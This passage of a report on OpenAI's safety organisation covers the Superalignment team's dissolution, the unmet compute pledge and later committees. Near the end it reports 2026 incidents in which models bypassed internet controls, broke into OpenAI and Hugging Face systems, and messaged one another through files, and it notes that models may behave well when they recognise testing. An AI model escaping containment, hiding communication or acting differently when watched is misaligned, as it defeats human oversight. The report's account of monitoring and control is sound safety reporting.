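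OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle in its letter to former staff. The fourth principle is more demanding because it would require a company to tolerate some leaks, though the signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists.

Kevin Roose, not Metz, reported on the letter for The New York Times. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Kokotajlo telling Roose that OpenAI's leaders were "recklessly racing to be the first" to AGI. The letter shows that other insiders had found it hard to speak, but it describes no specific incident and adds little to the evidence for Leike's particular claims.

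### Leike at Anthropic

Leike announced on 28 May 2024 that he was joining Anthropic to work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research", as The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* reported. Scalable oversight means helping people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. His new work was essentially the Superalignment team's programme at a competitor. He had criticised OpenAI only 11 days earlier, so he may already have been talking to Anthropic at the time.

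Early in 2025, Leike was nervous enough about deceptive behaviour in new models to write an internal memo about it, which he later said "didn't age well". By January 2026 he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been.

The main reason was automated auditing, in which one AI system puts the model under test in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. Another AI system then judges the result. Anthropic's models improved considerably on this measure between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Leike called the measure very imperfect. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. He thought this explained little of Anthropic's progress, but wrote that he could not speak for other companies' models. His favourable rating of GPT-5.2 is therefore less certain than his rating of Anthropic's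 models.

Leike still considered the alignment of superintelligence unsolved, because many current methods rely on researchers understanding what a model produces. He proposed automating alignment research, as he had at OpenAI. A reader replied that many copies of one model would tend to make the same subtle mistakes, with no independent researchers to catch them. Leike's post contains no answer to that objection, which seems serious for any plan that relies on automated research.

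Anthropic has faced criticism similar to Leike's criticism of OpenAI. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger had argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that current models were fairly well aligned, but said he remained very worried about future ones.

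Leike has said less in public about how OpenAI treats safety, but he spoke to The New Yorker for its investigation of Altman, which covered the Superalignment team and the 20% compute pledge. "It was a pretty effective retention tool," he told the magazine.

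## The dissolution of the Superalignment team and the unmet compute pledge

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike gave his reasons for resigning, Wired and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members into its other research groups. According to Kahn, about 25 people were still on the team when the company told them it was disbanding the group and reassigning them. The team had existed for just over ten months of its planned four years.

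OpenAI reassigned these people rather than laying them off, but many doubted that the change was little more than a reorganisation, partly because reports soon emerged that the company had not met its compute pledge to the team.

### What the 20% pledge meant

When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over four years. The words "to date" limited the pledge to what OpenAI had secured by then, just before its supply began to grow quickly. The pledge was easy to mistake for a larger one. In *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece from the same month, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira wrote that the company would dedicate 20% of its compute to the team, without mentioning the limit.

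Even the exact wording allows several interpretations. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% each year for four years, or 5% each year. It might also have meant 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

To illustrate how much these differ, suppose OpenAI was using 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and tripled its use annually. It would use 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units over the four years, or 4,000 in total.

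| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything OpenAI uses | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 5 units every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Mostly in the fourth year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |

The first row shows the promise as Shapira described it, which is ten times as large as the most generous reading of what OpenAI wrote. In this example, OpenAI could keep its written promise while using 2% of its compute on superintelligence, or even 0.5%.

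OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, so the first column matters most. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, because most of the compute wasn't due until 2026 or 2027. OpenAI could also argue that it pledged the compute to the problem rather than to one team, and that alignment research in other groups should count towards the pledge.

### What the team received

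Kahn's investigation appeared in Fortune on 21 May 2024 and drew on about six anonymous sources who knew the team's work. They said OpenAI never set aside the promised compute. The team got a much smaller allocation from the company's regular compute budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra chips, known internally as "flex" compute, but executives routinely turned down these requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

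All the sources agreed that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. By their account, then, OpenAI fell short even on the narrow reading of the pledge. A plan to provide most of the compute in the fourth year could still excuse a small allocation in the first. But it would not easily explain why executives kept refusing the flex requests, since they could have counted any extra chips towards the total. They most likely wanted the chips for something else.

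The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board crisis, while one said it had affected the team from the start. Both accounts could be right, but they suggest different explanations. If the shortage came with the crisis, the team may have suffered because Sutskever had fallen out of favour. If it was there from the start, OpenAI may never have had a workable plan to keep its promise.

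The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation supports the second explanation. According to the passage in *OpenAI #16*, Leike complained to Murati about the missing compute, and she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. The pledge was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Mowshowitz was especially angry that OpenAI had volunteered the promise, let people rely on it and then called it unrealistic.

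The magazine also reported that the team got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that the company was saving its better hardware for work that made money. In its quoted denial, OpenAI disputes that reason for the poor hardware but does not address the 1–2% figure.

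The New Yorker's figure is misleadingly similar to the 2% in the table, which is an average over four years of rapid growth. A team on that schedule would have had 20% of the company's compute in its first year. The New Yorker's figure fits only the last row, and nothing in either investigation suggests that OpenAI had adopted such a schedule.

Nobody has published the allocation records, and some of the same people may have spoken to both publications. They may have had grievances after losing their team. Still, the two accounts agree, and OpenAI could have corrected them by releasing its own figure. The team very likely got far less than a reasonable person would have expected from the announcement.

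### Whether the work needed its own team

Critics thought OpenAI had taken away what was left of the team's budget and influence by dissolving it. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments over compute. After Leike also left, the remaining researchers had to compete for chips inside groups that had other priorities.

Others saw advantages in the change. The AI safety experts who had questioned the team's separation told The Information that it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic" with the people who build the models. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *Exodus at OpenAI* that some of the best methods for controlling current models came from researchers who were mainly worried about future ones. Such researchers may do more good working next to the developers who use their methods.

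OpenAI put Schulman in charge of both the safety of current models and the longer-term superalignment research. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model*, a source familiar with the company's thinking said OpenAI expected the combined work to be more effective and planned to invest more in it over time.

Commercial products also pay for research. At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Even if he was right, OpenAI already had its for-profit arm when it made the pledge, so the need for one doesn't explain why the team received less compute than promised.

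Later departures suggest that integration did not work as OpenAI had hoped. Schulman left in August 2024, less than three months after he took over the work. That month, Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. Those who had left included Collin Burns, first author on the weak-to-strong paper. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," Kokotajlo said.

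Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, admitted that he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons for leaving. He also said that some of the Superalignment researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought the AI safety community's fears for humanity were overhyped, so they presumably saw little loss in the departures.

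On balance, the critics have the stronger argument about 2024. OpenAI may well have been right that safety researchers should work more closely with the rest of the company. But Leike had complained about a lack of compute, and reorganizing the team would not provide more. OpenAI could have integrated the team and also given it the promised compute.

### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May, Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI Says It Has Begun Training a New Flagship A.I. Model* that the company was training a successor to GPT-4 and that the training could take nine months or more. OpenAI had also created a Safety and Security Committee to address the risks of AI. It announced the committee and the new model in the same blog post, 11 days after news of the Superalignment team's dissolution.

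Four directors led it: Taylor as chairman, D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The other members were OpenAI employees:

- Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist
- John Schulman, the head of alignment science
- Aleksander Mądry, the head of preparedness
- Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems
- Matt Knight, the head of security

The committee had 90 days to evaluate and further develop OpenAI's safety processes. It would then make recommendations to the full board, though Axios noted that it could only advise. OpenAI would publish an update on the recommendations it adopted. The company also planned to consult outsiders, including the former US cybersecurity official Rob Joyce.

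Associated Press' *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training* (2024) described the committee as "filled with company insiders". Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, expected Altman's role to attract scrutiny after Leike's criticisms. (Morris wrote that Altman would lead the committee, but Taylor was its chairman.) The Information pointed out that the four directors on the committee made up half of the board they were supposed to advise. These were fair objections. A chief executive who decides when to release a model is badly placed to judge whether the company is releasing it too soon, and the employees on the committee worked for him.

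That September, OpenAI dealt with the most obvious problem by turning the group into an independent board committee without Altman. It also gave the committee the power to delay a release. The new chairman was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had joined the board in August.

Executives still make most of the decisions. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for powerful models. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. How much protection this provides depends on whether the committee is willing to overrule the executives, which is hard to judge from outside.

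### Later teams, formed and closed

OpenAI kept reorganising its safety work. In September 2024 it set up a small Mission Alignment team to promote its mission inside and outside the company. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI, as the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had also disbanded the Mission Alignment team.

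OpenAI made a larger change in July 2026, when it put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

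The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff on existing teams and described this as streamlining before a planned stock market listing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the story and objected that no single team now had "the whole picture".

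A spokesperson replied the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Constantin added the denial to the article and admitted that she should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both sides describe much the same arrangement and mostly disagree about whether several specialists who report to the same person are still a team.

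These changes make promises harder to track. In 2023 anyone could ask the Superalignment team whether it had received its compute. Once OpenAI had spread the researchers across other groups, no one outside the company could tell how much it was spending on the same problem. The changes don't prove that OpenAI was doing less safety work, though, and companies that grow this fast reorganise constantly.

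When The New Yorker asked to interview OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, the prevention of human extinction or a similar disaster, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." The remark, which Tech Brew relayed, was embarrassing because OpenAI had warned of human extinction when it announced the Superalignment team. But one representative's confusion is not good evidence about what the researchers were doing.

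### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models when some of them bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The models had been passing messages to one another by writing files to an internal software service, which they also used to reach the internet. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

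On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the highest risk level in the Preparedness Framework. Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (2026) quoted Glaese as saying that OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal".

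In 2024, Leike had asked for more work on monitoring and security. OpenAI now admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The company introduced a system that checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20% to inference compute, the compute used to run models, wherever it was applied. The 2023 pledge was also for 20%, but the match is a coincidence, and the new figure is not a share of all OpenAI's compute. The monitoring does show that the company will devote a lot of compute to safety when the danger is immediate. The Superalignment team was asking for compute to prepare for models that did not exist yet, and that work is much easier to put off.

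The new system was tested on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a flaw in the service that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August it had told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, so the response looks slow by OpenAI's own standard. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two more barriers.

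OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* came out during that pause, on 28 September. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power rely on similar documents. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft.

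OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the arrangements that followed. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

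These commitments are more concrete than the compute pledge, because an investigator could check whether a review took place or how long a shutdown took. Most are ways to contain a model that may be misaligned. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI wrote that it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. The company had given the Superalignment team until mid-2027 to solve a harder version of that problem.
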